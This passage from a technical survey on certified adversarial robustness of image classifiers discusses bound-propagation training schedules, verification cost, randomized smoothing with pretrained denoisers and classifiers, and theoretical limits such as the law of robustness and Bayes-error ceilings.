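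More varied data is unlikely to be the cause. If every epoch used 50,000 images, as in the Lipschitz experiments, a network trained with 5 million generated images had the same mix of real and generated images, and the same number of training steps, as one trained with 50,000 generated images.

A badly scaled training schedule is a more likely explanation, because when the number of epochs doubled, training could use about twice as many generated images before certified accuracy fell. For example, the results for 500,000 images at 260 epochs and 1 million at 520 are almost identical. Certified training gradually increases the radius from zero, usually for both the attack and the interval bounds. If the code measured the length of this increase in passes through the entire dataset, while each epoch covered only 50,000 images, adding images would make the radius rise more slowly.

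Suppose the intended ramp was 80 epochs, the length that Mao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Adding 200,000 generated images makes the dataset five times its original size, so the ramp would take 400 epochs. A 260-epoch run would end at about 65% of the full radius, and a 520-epoch run would finish the ramp. With 5 million generated images, the ramp would take 8,080 epochs, and a 260-epoch run would end at 3% of the radius, which is close to ordinary training. On this assumption, the ramp would have finished only in the runs with up to 100,000 generated images at 260 epochs and up to 200,000 at 520, which are also the only runs whose certified accuracy stayed above 30%.

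This explanation is inferred from the reported accuracies, and there could be another fault in the code. Checking the training radius at the end of each run would show whether the explanation is right. Until someone does so, the sweep is poor evidence about generated data. Even the runs with 50,000 or 100,000 images, where certified accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points, may have spent too little time at the full radius. It is therefore unknown whether bound propagation benefits from more data.

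This problem does not affect the runs without generated images. In those runs, doubling the number of epochs raised certified accuracy from 35.08% to 35.95%, slightly above AD-CERT's 35.84%. This is a single comparison, and the gain is not much larger than the variation between seeds.

### Verification time as a separate limit

For networks trained with bound propagation, the fastest bounds often fail to prove robustness that a longer calculation can establish. Complete verifiers use branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the problem into cases, by input range or by the state of uncertain ReLU units, until it finds a proof or an adversarial example, or runs out of time.

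The extra compute matters most at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues compiled results for the original MTL-IBP networks with both kinds of verification:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Certified with cheap bounds | Certified with complete verification |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% |

At 2/255, complete verification alone added almost 12 points, more than any increase in width did on this dataset. With bounds that take little compute, MTL-IBP scored below the 52.85% of the 2021 version of plain IBP, so its lead depends entirely on complete verification. At 8/255, training keeps the bounds so tight that complete verification adds less than a point.

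Complete verification can also take far more time than training. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments at 2/255, a search of 300 MTL-IBP training runs took 237 hours, while fully verifying the ten best networks took 1,315 hours. Verification averaged 47 seconds per test image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, so verifying one network on all 10,000 images took about five and a half days on one H100 GPU. At 8/255, the average was 12 seconds per image, or about 33 hours per network.

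Altstidl and colleagues estimate that some of their networks would have needed up to two weeks each to evaluate, so the asterisked figures cover only the images completed in a day. The unfinished runs contained more of the hard images, so these figures may not represent the full test set. Most of the runs with a smaller weight on the interval loss also did not finish within a day, even without generated images.

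So far, verification time seems to depend more on the training method than on width. With the standard CNN7 at 2/255, plain IBP networks took 7 seconds per image and SABR networks took 52. In the architecture comparison, which had a 300-second limit, narrow MTL-IBP networks averaged 17 seconds and wide ones 14. These averages understate the difficulty of images on which the verifier ran out of time, and they cover only a fourfold range of sizes, up to about 35 million parameters. Networks with 16 times the standard width were tested only with fast interval bounds, so nobody has shown that complete verification remains practical at that size.

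Shorter verification time limits can make comparing methods faster. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, MTL-IBP's total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and they still identified mostly the same networks as the best. (They describe the reduction as more than tenfold, but these figures give about sixfold.) Certified accuracy is somewhat lower with the shorter limit, so results with different limits are not directly comparable. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future training methods aim for networks that can be certified by verifiers that need little compute.

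A perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points to AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 and 0.9 at 8/255, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 68.39% and 36.69%. Other networks could gain more. In Melis and colleagues' own comparison at 2/255, CC-DIST had higher AutoAttack accuracy than AD-CERT (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). With unlimited verification time, their ranking by certified accuracy could reverse.

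## Randomized smoothing with large pretrained models

Bound-propagation networks have stayed small, and Lipschitz networks need specially designed layers at every size. Randomized smoothing avoids both restrictions because it can use any existing network as its base classifier. The network classifies noisy copies of an image, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction. On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, researchers have certified up to 64.6% of test images this way, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. But smoothing's guarantee is only probabilistic. All radii below are ℓ2.

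### Why the network's structure does not matter

Suppose the base classifier gives the most common label to a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each colour value. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Researchers usually replace p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p₁, which reduces the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁).

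The proof bounds how many votes an adversary can take from a label. Changing the image by a distance ε shifts the cloud of noisy copies by ε. If ε is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Of all classifiers that give a label to a share p₁ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ε/σ), which stays above one half as long as ε is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). This bound holds for networks of any architecture or size, and Cohen and colleagues showed that no larger radius can be proved from the votes alone.

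Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constraint, but through averaging over noise rather than through the layers. The Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ times the change in the image.

The base classifier does have to label noisy images consistently. The formula gives the vote share needed for each certificate:

| Noise level σ | Share needed for radius 0.5 | Share needed for radius 1 |
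|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 84.1% |

### What more votes can add

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it from n votes and uses a lower confidence bound. If all n votes agree and the allowed failure probability is 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), because a network with a lower true share would produce n unanimous votes less than 0.1% of the time. The largest radius that n votes can certify is therefore

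R_max = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

| Votes | Largest radius | Gain from ten times the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | – |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 30% |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 19% |
| 1 million | 4.35σ | 14% |
| 10 million | 4.83σ | 11% |

Even these gains apply only to images whose noisy copies the network always labels correctly. If it labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly, the true radius is 2.33σ, and no number of votes can certify more than that. Certification typically reaches about 2.21σ with 10,000 votes and about 2.29σ with 100,000.

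In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.6% to 63.0% at radius 0.5 and from 45.2% to 45.6% at radius 1. Each gain is two of the 500 test images, and the time per image rose from 6 to 53 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximate formulas for how the expected radius depends on the number of votes, which apply equally to models that process both images and text. Beyond about 10,000 votes, a better base classifier usually helps far more than additional votes.

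### A diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier

Ordinary classifiers make poor base classifiers because they are not trained on heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, with a separate network for each noise level. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the alternative of putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of a fixed, pretrained classifier. It certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1.

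Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such models learn to remove noise at many levels, so the main task is to find the diffusion step t whose noise matches σ:

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

where α_t measures how much of the original image remains at step t. The method adds noise to the image, rescales it to match that step, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. It then repeats this thousands of times for the vote.

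On ImageNet, the denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT-Large, had 305 million. Without noise, the classifier labels 88.6% of images correctly. With 10,000 votes per image and no retraining, the pair certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1, compared with best earlier results of 57.0% and 44.6%. At radius 3, however, the pair certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

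Training the denoiser on a wide range of noise levels improved classification accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a different range of noise, and measured how accurately a fixed classifier labelled the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. They did not vary the denoiser's size.

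### What the noise level costs

The ImageNet results at each noise level show the trade-off:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The lowest noise level lowers BEiT's ordinary accuracy by about 6 points, and the highest lowers it by almost 29. The certified accuracies of zero come from the limit on votes. With 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80, so certified accuracy at radius 1 is zero for any base classifier.

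Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is heavy, the denoiser adds details that were not in the original image, including features of the wrong class. Lei and colleagues point to a more basic limit. Noisy copies of an image resemble the original less as the noise grows, and where copies from different classes overlap, a network of any size will make errors.

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, compared with a certified radius of 1. Larger images tolerate more noise because it partly averages out between neighbouring pixels. This may help explain why Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet but at most 36.4% on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 has a hundredth as many classes.

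One way to reduce the accuracy lost to noise is to choose σ separately for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method uses one smoothed network to choose σ and certify that the choice doesn't change near the image, and a second to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. On ImageNet, they report relative gains in certified accuracy of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Inference takes about 60% more compute.

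### Do larger base classifiers certify more images?

Two groups each trained their own kind of smoothed classifier at different sizes on ImageNet. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, first trained a vision transformer to rebuild images from noisy copies with three quarters of the patches hidden. They then trained it to classify noisy images, with a penalty for giving different answers on different noisy copies of the same image. Their model, DMAE, needs no separate denoiser and used only ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Lei and colleagues first trained their model, rRCM, to represent an image similarly at neighbouring noise levels, then trained it on the labels.

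The table shows the results at the best noise level for each radius, which is 0.25 for radius 0.5 and 0.5 for radius 1.

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Clean, σ = 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 26 million | 67.0% | 49.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 857 million | 82.8% | 71.1% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| DMAE, smaller | 87 million | 78.1% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 57.9% |
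| DMAE, larger | 304 million | 81.7% | 73.6% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| rRCM, smaller | 90 million | 76.8% | 63.0% | 67.2% | 45.6% |
| rRCM, larger | 177 million | 77.4% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 51.2% |

Within each design, the larger network certified more images, especially at radius 1. At that radius, DMAE's certified accuracy rose 6.7 points with 3.5 times as many parameters, or about 3.7 points per doubling. rRCM gained 5.6 points from roughly one doubling, and LipNeXt gained 1.3 points from one to two billion parameters. Enlarging the smoothed models also narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy, from 15.1 to 13.0 points for DMAE and from 21.6 to 17.0 for rRCM, but the gap widened in LipNeXt's 400-class sweep.

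In DMAE, the larger network was also pretrained for longer than the smaller one, 1,600 epochs compared with 1,100. Going from 700 to 1,100 epochs had added 2.4 points at radius 1 for the smaller network, so longer training may account for part of the 6.7-point difference between the two. The rRCM comparison used 500 test images. Lei and colleagues also trained a 25-million-parameter version and report that performance had not levelled off with model size or batch size, but two or three sizes are too few to fit a scaling law.

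Model size doesn't reliably predict certified robustness across designs, as was also true for Lipschitz networks. The larger DMAE outperforms Carlini and colleagues' pair with about a third of the parameters and no outside data. Leaving the penalty for inconsistent answers out of its final training stage lowered certified accuracy at radius 1 from 64.6% to 59.3%, almost as large an effect as that of model size. In 2022, the smaller DMAE had already certified more images at both radii than rRCM. Lei and colleagues describe rRCM's results as state of the art, but their comparison omits DMAE.

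### Clean accuracy and consistent votes

Certified accuracy seems to rise with the classifier's clean accuracy when the rest of the method stays the same. Lei and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues but replaced the original classifier, BEiT, with a smaller one that labels 81.35% of ImageNet images correctly, about 7 points fewer than BEiT. Certified accuracy was 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1, which is 10 and 13 points lower than with BEiT. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) likewise argues that the classifier largely limits denoise-then-classify methods, and it uses the diffusion model as the classifier instead.

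The relationship between clean and certified accuracy is much weaker across methods. At σ = 0.5, the larger DMAE model has a clean accuracy of 77.6%, and Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and classifier reach 77.1%, but DMAE's certified accuracy at radius 1 is 10 points higher. A smoothed classifier can label an image correctly with a narrow majority of the votes, but a certificate at that radius requires 97.7% of them. Training for consistent answers can therefore raise certified accuracy without raising clean accuracy.

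An experiment by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. They put two classifiers behind the same 50-million-parameter denoiser and briefly finetuned each on denoised images. The smaller classifier, a WideResNet, had been trained only on CIFAR-10, while the larger one, a vision transformer, had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much bigger dataset.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy without noise | Certified at 0.5, before and after finetuning | Certified at 1, before and after finetuning |
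|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 36 million parameters | 95.2% | 55.7% → 63.8% | 26.1% → 36.4% |
| Vision transformer, 87 million | 97.9% | 63.0% → 65.5% | 32.1% → 35.5% |

Before finetuning, the transformer led by 7.3 points at radius 0.5. After finetuning, it led by 1.7 points at that radius and was slightly behind at radius 1. Most of its advantage evidently came from handling the denoiser's imperfect output better, which the smaller network could learn to do with little compute. The experiment changed both model size and pretraining data, so it cannot separate their effects.

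Pretrained smoothed models also compare well with Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at larger radii. After further pretraining on CIFAR-10, the smaller DMAE model reached 67.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The best LipNeXt model reached 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), which is easier to certify.

### A small chance of error and thousands of passes

At a failure probability of 0.1%, a test set of 1,000 images would contain at most about one wrong certificate on average, which hardly affects the reported accuracy. A system that certified a million images could issue up to about a thousand wrong certificates. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering the risk takes many more votes. By the formula for unanimous votes, however, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same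 maximum radius takes only twice as many votes, although no finite number reduces it to zero.

The compute needed for certification is harder to avoid. Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image for Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 votes, so certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one GPU about 134 days. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image. Smoothing also takes longer with a larger base classifier. The larger rRCM took 101 seconds per image, compared with 53 for the smaller one.

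Using more compute for denoising has given mixed results. DensePure, a later method, denoises each copy in several steps and combines five such reconstructions. It took 52 minutes per image when Lei and colleagues ran it. At radius 0.5, it certified 64.6% of images, compared with 61.0% for the single-step method using the same classifier. At radius 1, however, DensePure certified 38.4% and the single-step method 41.4%.

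*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* estimates the vote from a linear approximation of the network around each image, to avoid the noisy passes. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Its certified accuracies are not comparable with those above, because its certificates depend on how accurate the approximation is.

The guarantee is for an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. To make predictions, Cohen and colleagues used far fewer copies and let the classifier abstain when the vote was too close. Their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attack within the certified radius cannot change the ideal majority label, but it can make the vote close enough to force many abstentions. Preventing this would require certifying a wider majority, which shrinks the radius.

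## What theory says about required size, required data and the ceiling

Experiments show how certified accuracy has changed with model size and data, but not whether a much better classifier exists or what it would take to find one. Several theorems address these questions, but they all depend on assumptions about the data, and most restrict image classifiers less than their best-known statements suggest.

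### The law of robustness

In classical theory, a model can fit n data points once it has about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n·d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. Their theorem covers models that fit noisy labels too well. Let σ² be the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain, and suppose that a model f with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

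Lip(f) ≳ (ε/σ) · √(n·d/p)

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant. Keeping it near 1 therefore requires p to be at least about n·d.

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the weights are not extremely large, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, with less variation as d grows. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

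A simplified version of the argument uses d-dimensional inputs with random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be near 1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share. One of the two shares is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least nd/p.

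Later work has extended the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for classifiers, which output a label instead of a smooth score. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, and again shows that a large distance requires about n·d parameters.

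Having that many parameters does not make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores every training image with its label and places a smooth bump around each one. It fits the training set with a small Lipschitz constant, but it returns zero for any image far from all the stored ones, so it does not generalize. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random-features models, in which only the last layer learns, never became robust, however many parameters they had. A model that approximates the training of a whole network became robust at about n·d parameters.

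### Comparing n·d with real networks

The table compares n·d with the size of the largest LipNeXt that Hu and colleagues trained on each dataset's real images. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have colour values, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. The table therefore includes some estimates of that dimension.

| Dataset | Dimension used | n·d | Largest LipNeXt |
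|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 3,072 (all values) | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 28 (nearest-neighbour estimate) | 1.4 × 10⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 150,528 (all values) | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 700 to 7,000 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 40 (published estimate) | 5 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁹ |

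Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They suggested that such models might not exist yet simply because networks were about a hundred times too small. Their estimate assumes the full collection of 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of colour values. These figures imply a dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. For the 1.28 million images that researchers usually train on, the same dimension gives only 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ parameters. The largest LipNeXt is already in that range and certifies 41.2% of test images at ℓ2 radius 36/255.

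The choice of dimension changes the estimate by a factor of about 100 on CIFAR-10 and almost 4,000 on ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke warn that data confined to a small region can behave as if its dimension were larger, so the lowest estimates may be too low. They call the comparison highly speculative.

On CIFAR-10, the full n·d lies between the sizes of LipNeXt's 64-million and 256-million-parameter versions. The larger version improved certified accuracy only at the smallest test radius, so there was no marked change on passing n·d. von Berg and colleagues trained ordinary networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training images. The average distance to the decision boundary grew with width and then levelled off. They estimated this distance with attacks, and the fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so the experiment supports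 the direction of the law but not a particular threshold.

The radius matters even more than the dimension. The law measures Lipschitz constants for inputs whose typical length is about 1 and labels of 1 and −1. A Lipschitz constant near 1 then means that the label survives changes about as large as the image itself. Researchers test much smaller changes. If images have typical length R and the label must hold within radius r, the score may fall from 1 to 0 over the distance r, which corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of R/r in the law's units. Substituting this into the law gives

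p ≳ n · d · (r/R)²

A typical CIFAR-10 image lies at a distance of about 14 from the average image, which is about 100 times the radius 36/255. The required number of parameters therefore drops by a factor of about 10,000, to about 16,000. This is fewer than the number of training images, so robustness at this radius requires no more parameters than fitting the labels already does. At ℓ2 radius 1.74, which covers every change allowed at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the requirement is about 2.4 million parameters. On ImageNet at radius 1, it is about 20 million, less than a quarter of the size of LiResNet.

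This rough calculation leaves out constants and logarithms, and including the constants weakens the requirement further. Peter's explicit version of the bound has a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. Even if the Lipschitz constant must be 1, and ε and the isoperimetry constant are also set to 1, this version proves only that CIFAR-10 needs at least about 600 parameters and ImageNet about 700,000. Peter did not try to optimise these constants, so the true minimum may be much higher.

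The calculation also explains how Béthune and colleagues' network, with only a fortieth of n·d parameters, could fit random CIFAR-100 labels and still certify most of its training images.

Two of the law's assumptions are also doubtful for photographs. Nobody has established that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version for any bounded data, but its bound, ε·√(n/p), is much weaker because it lacks the factor d. The law also applies only to models that fit noise in the training labels, and a classifier can be accurate and robust on new images without doing that. The law therefore gives neither a minimum size for a given certified accuracy on a test set nor a good reason to think that today's certified networks are too small.

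### Extra examples in a Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which one example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Each input has d values, and inputs scatter around a fixed vector θ in one class and around −θ in the other. A typical entry of θ has size 1, while the noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4), so a single value reveals almost nothing about the class.

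A learner with one example can use that example as the weights of a linear classifier. The errors in the individual weights are large, but they mostly cancel when the classifier adds up d products, and it mislabels at most 1% of new inputs. An ℓ∞ adversary stops them from cancelling. By moving every value by ε in the direction that hurts most, the adversary lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about ε·d·σ. The score itself is only about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier withstands the attack once

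ε·σ/√n ≲ 1, which means n ≳ ε²·σ² ≈ ε²·√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every method has a robust error close to 50%, whatever model or compute it uses. √d is about 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and 388 for inputs the size of ImageNet photographs.

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the distribution. In a second problem, every value is either 1 or −1, and examples from each class tend to match that class's pattern of signs. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 erases any small perturbation, so one example is again enough. Adding this rounding step also sharply reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Learning robustly from few examples can therefore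 depend on building the right operation into the network.

Schmidt and colleagues found that, under attack, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 could fit its training images but reached only 47% accuracy on test images. They suggested that the dataset might be too small. Later networks trained on the same 50,000 photographs, or on images generated from them, scored well above 47%, so the photographs did not limit accuracy to that level, although generated data clearly helped.

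### A problem that needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert proved a much stronger separation, which they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples, they construct a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from that many examples.

With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, each input in the construction has only 23 features. The first 22 are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, so they select one of 2²² ≈ 4.2 million corners of a hypercube. A hidden rule assigns a label to every corner, and the family contains every possible rule. The last feature has the same sign as the label but a tiny magnitude, δ.

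Reading the sign of the last feature gives 100% accuracy on unperturbed inputs. A classifier that rounds the first 22 features and then applies the hidden rule is perfectly robust to changes smaller than 1, because rounding undoes them. But an adversary who can move the input by δ can set the last feature to zero, so the learner has to know the rule to be robust. Its 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners. The labels of the other corners are independent of the training data, so the learner can only guess them, and its robust accuracy averaged over all rules is at most 50.6%.

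Prach and Lampert also proved that enough data does solve the problem. If each input consists of d values between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius δ, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. Because a robust classifier exists at radius δ, inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart. If a test input has a training example within δ, a perturbation of δ/2 leaves that example at most 1.5δ away and every example of another class at least 1.5δ away. The proof divides the input space into boxes of width δ and shows that, with this number of examples, most test inputs share a box with a training example.

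The upper and lower bounds both grow exponentially with the dimension, but the upper bound is useless as a practical estimate. For a guarantee at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it exceeds 10³⁶⁰⁰ images. The proof for ℓ2 perturbations may require even more.

The impossibility result averages over all labelling rules, and almost all of those rules have no pattern, so the label of one corner gives no information about the label of the next. Photographs do have patterns, since similar objects share shapes and colours. In the hypercube problem, going from 25,000 to 50,000 examples raises the highest possible robust accuracy from 50.3% to 50.6%, and large gains come only after millions of examples. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, each doubling added about 5 points of certified accuracy, starting from a few dozen images. CIFAR-10 does have faint features that help only non-robust classifiers, but its stronger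 features are clearly learnable.

The theorem therefore proves that a task can be easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly, even when a robust classifier exists. It doesn't predict how many photographs it takes to train a robust classifier. It also assumes that the learner has only its training set, whereas pretraining on other images could supply some of the missing structure.

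### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Some images are ambiguous, so even an ideal classifier makes mistakes. If images with identical pixel values show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all images. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) used it to argue that certified accuracy has a ceiling.

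A robust classifier must give an image's label to every point in the neighbourhood around it. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each image evenly over its neighbourhood, which blurs the distribution of each class. They prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error and usually increases it. On one synthetic dataset, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. They also count any point too close to the boundary between the blurred classes as an error. For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, this gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

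No network trained with bound propagation has exceeded this ceiling. The best result at that radius is AD-CERT's 65.08%, 2.4 points below it. But the ceiling is supposed to hold for every classifier and every kind of proof, and randomized smoothing has probably already exceeded it. Changing each of 3,072 values by at most 2/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, so any ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.435 or more also covers ℓ∞ radius 2/255. DMAE, the smoothed vision transformer of Wu, Ye and colleagues, certified 67.1% of CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5. It exceeds the ceiling if another 0.4% of the test images have certified radii between 0.435 and 0.5. This is very likely, since the certified accuracy of a comparable smoothed transformer fell by 30 points between radii 0.5 and 1. The certificates are probabilistic, but their small chance of failure hardly affects the total.

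Adversarial training gives similar evidence, but without proofs. Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of test images at radius 8/255, four times as large as 2/255. Unless stronger attacks would fool it on many more images, its true robust accuracy at 2/255 is also above 67.49%.

Two weaknesses in the number may explain this. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump around each sample and adding the bumps up. In 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The formula also seems to count the radius twice, because it blurs the data by the radius and then requires robustness around the blurred points.

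For example, suppose that in one dimension one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the other is spread evenly from 1.22 to 2.22, and the radius is 0.1. A boundary at 1.11 classifies every point robustly because the nearest data is 0.11 away. But blurring extends the first class up to 1.1 and the second down to 1.12, so about 1.6% of the blurred data lies within 0.1 of the other class. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 98.4%, although the true ceiling is 100%.

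The general idea still holds despite these objections. If classes really overlap within the radius, no classifier can be robust on all images, and the ceiling falls as the radius grows. But 67.49% should not be treated as the limit for CIFAR-10. The human labelling study used to estimate the 90% plateau in accuracy under attack suggests a much higher limit, even at 8/255.

The limit is also weaker if the definition of robustness allows a small share of the possible perturbations to change the label. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the error is then bounded by the Bayes error for a much smaller neighbourhood.

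### What interval bounds can prove

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function, and interval bound propagation on that network gives output bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box of inputs. So if a network is accurate and a complete verifier can prove it robust, another network exists that is about as accurate and that interval bound propagation can certify.

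Interval analysis can give different bounds for two networks that compute the same function. In an example from Baader and colleagues, the function's values lie between 0 and 1, but the analysis returns the range 0 to 1 for one small network and 0 to 1.5 for the other.

The general construction by Baader and colleagues cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from local bumps on a grid of inputs. Clipping keeps the bounds for each slice between 0 and 1, and at most four slices can loosen the final bounds. However, a grid with just two points along each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ points. They left open how large such a network has to be and whether training could find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and proves that no efficient general construction exists.

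Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved an apparently opposite result. For one dataset of three points on a line, no ReLU network of any shape has interval proofs at every radius up to the radius where neighbourhoods of different classes would meet. Networks with one hidden layer are limited even at smaller radii. If points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, no such network can have interval proofs at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. At half the greatest possible radius (α = 0.5), that means nine or more points. One hidden layer is always enough to classify the points robustly, so the limit comes from the method of proof.

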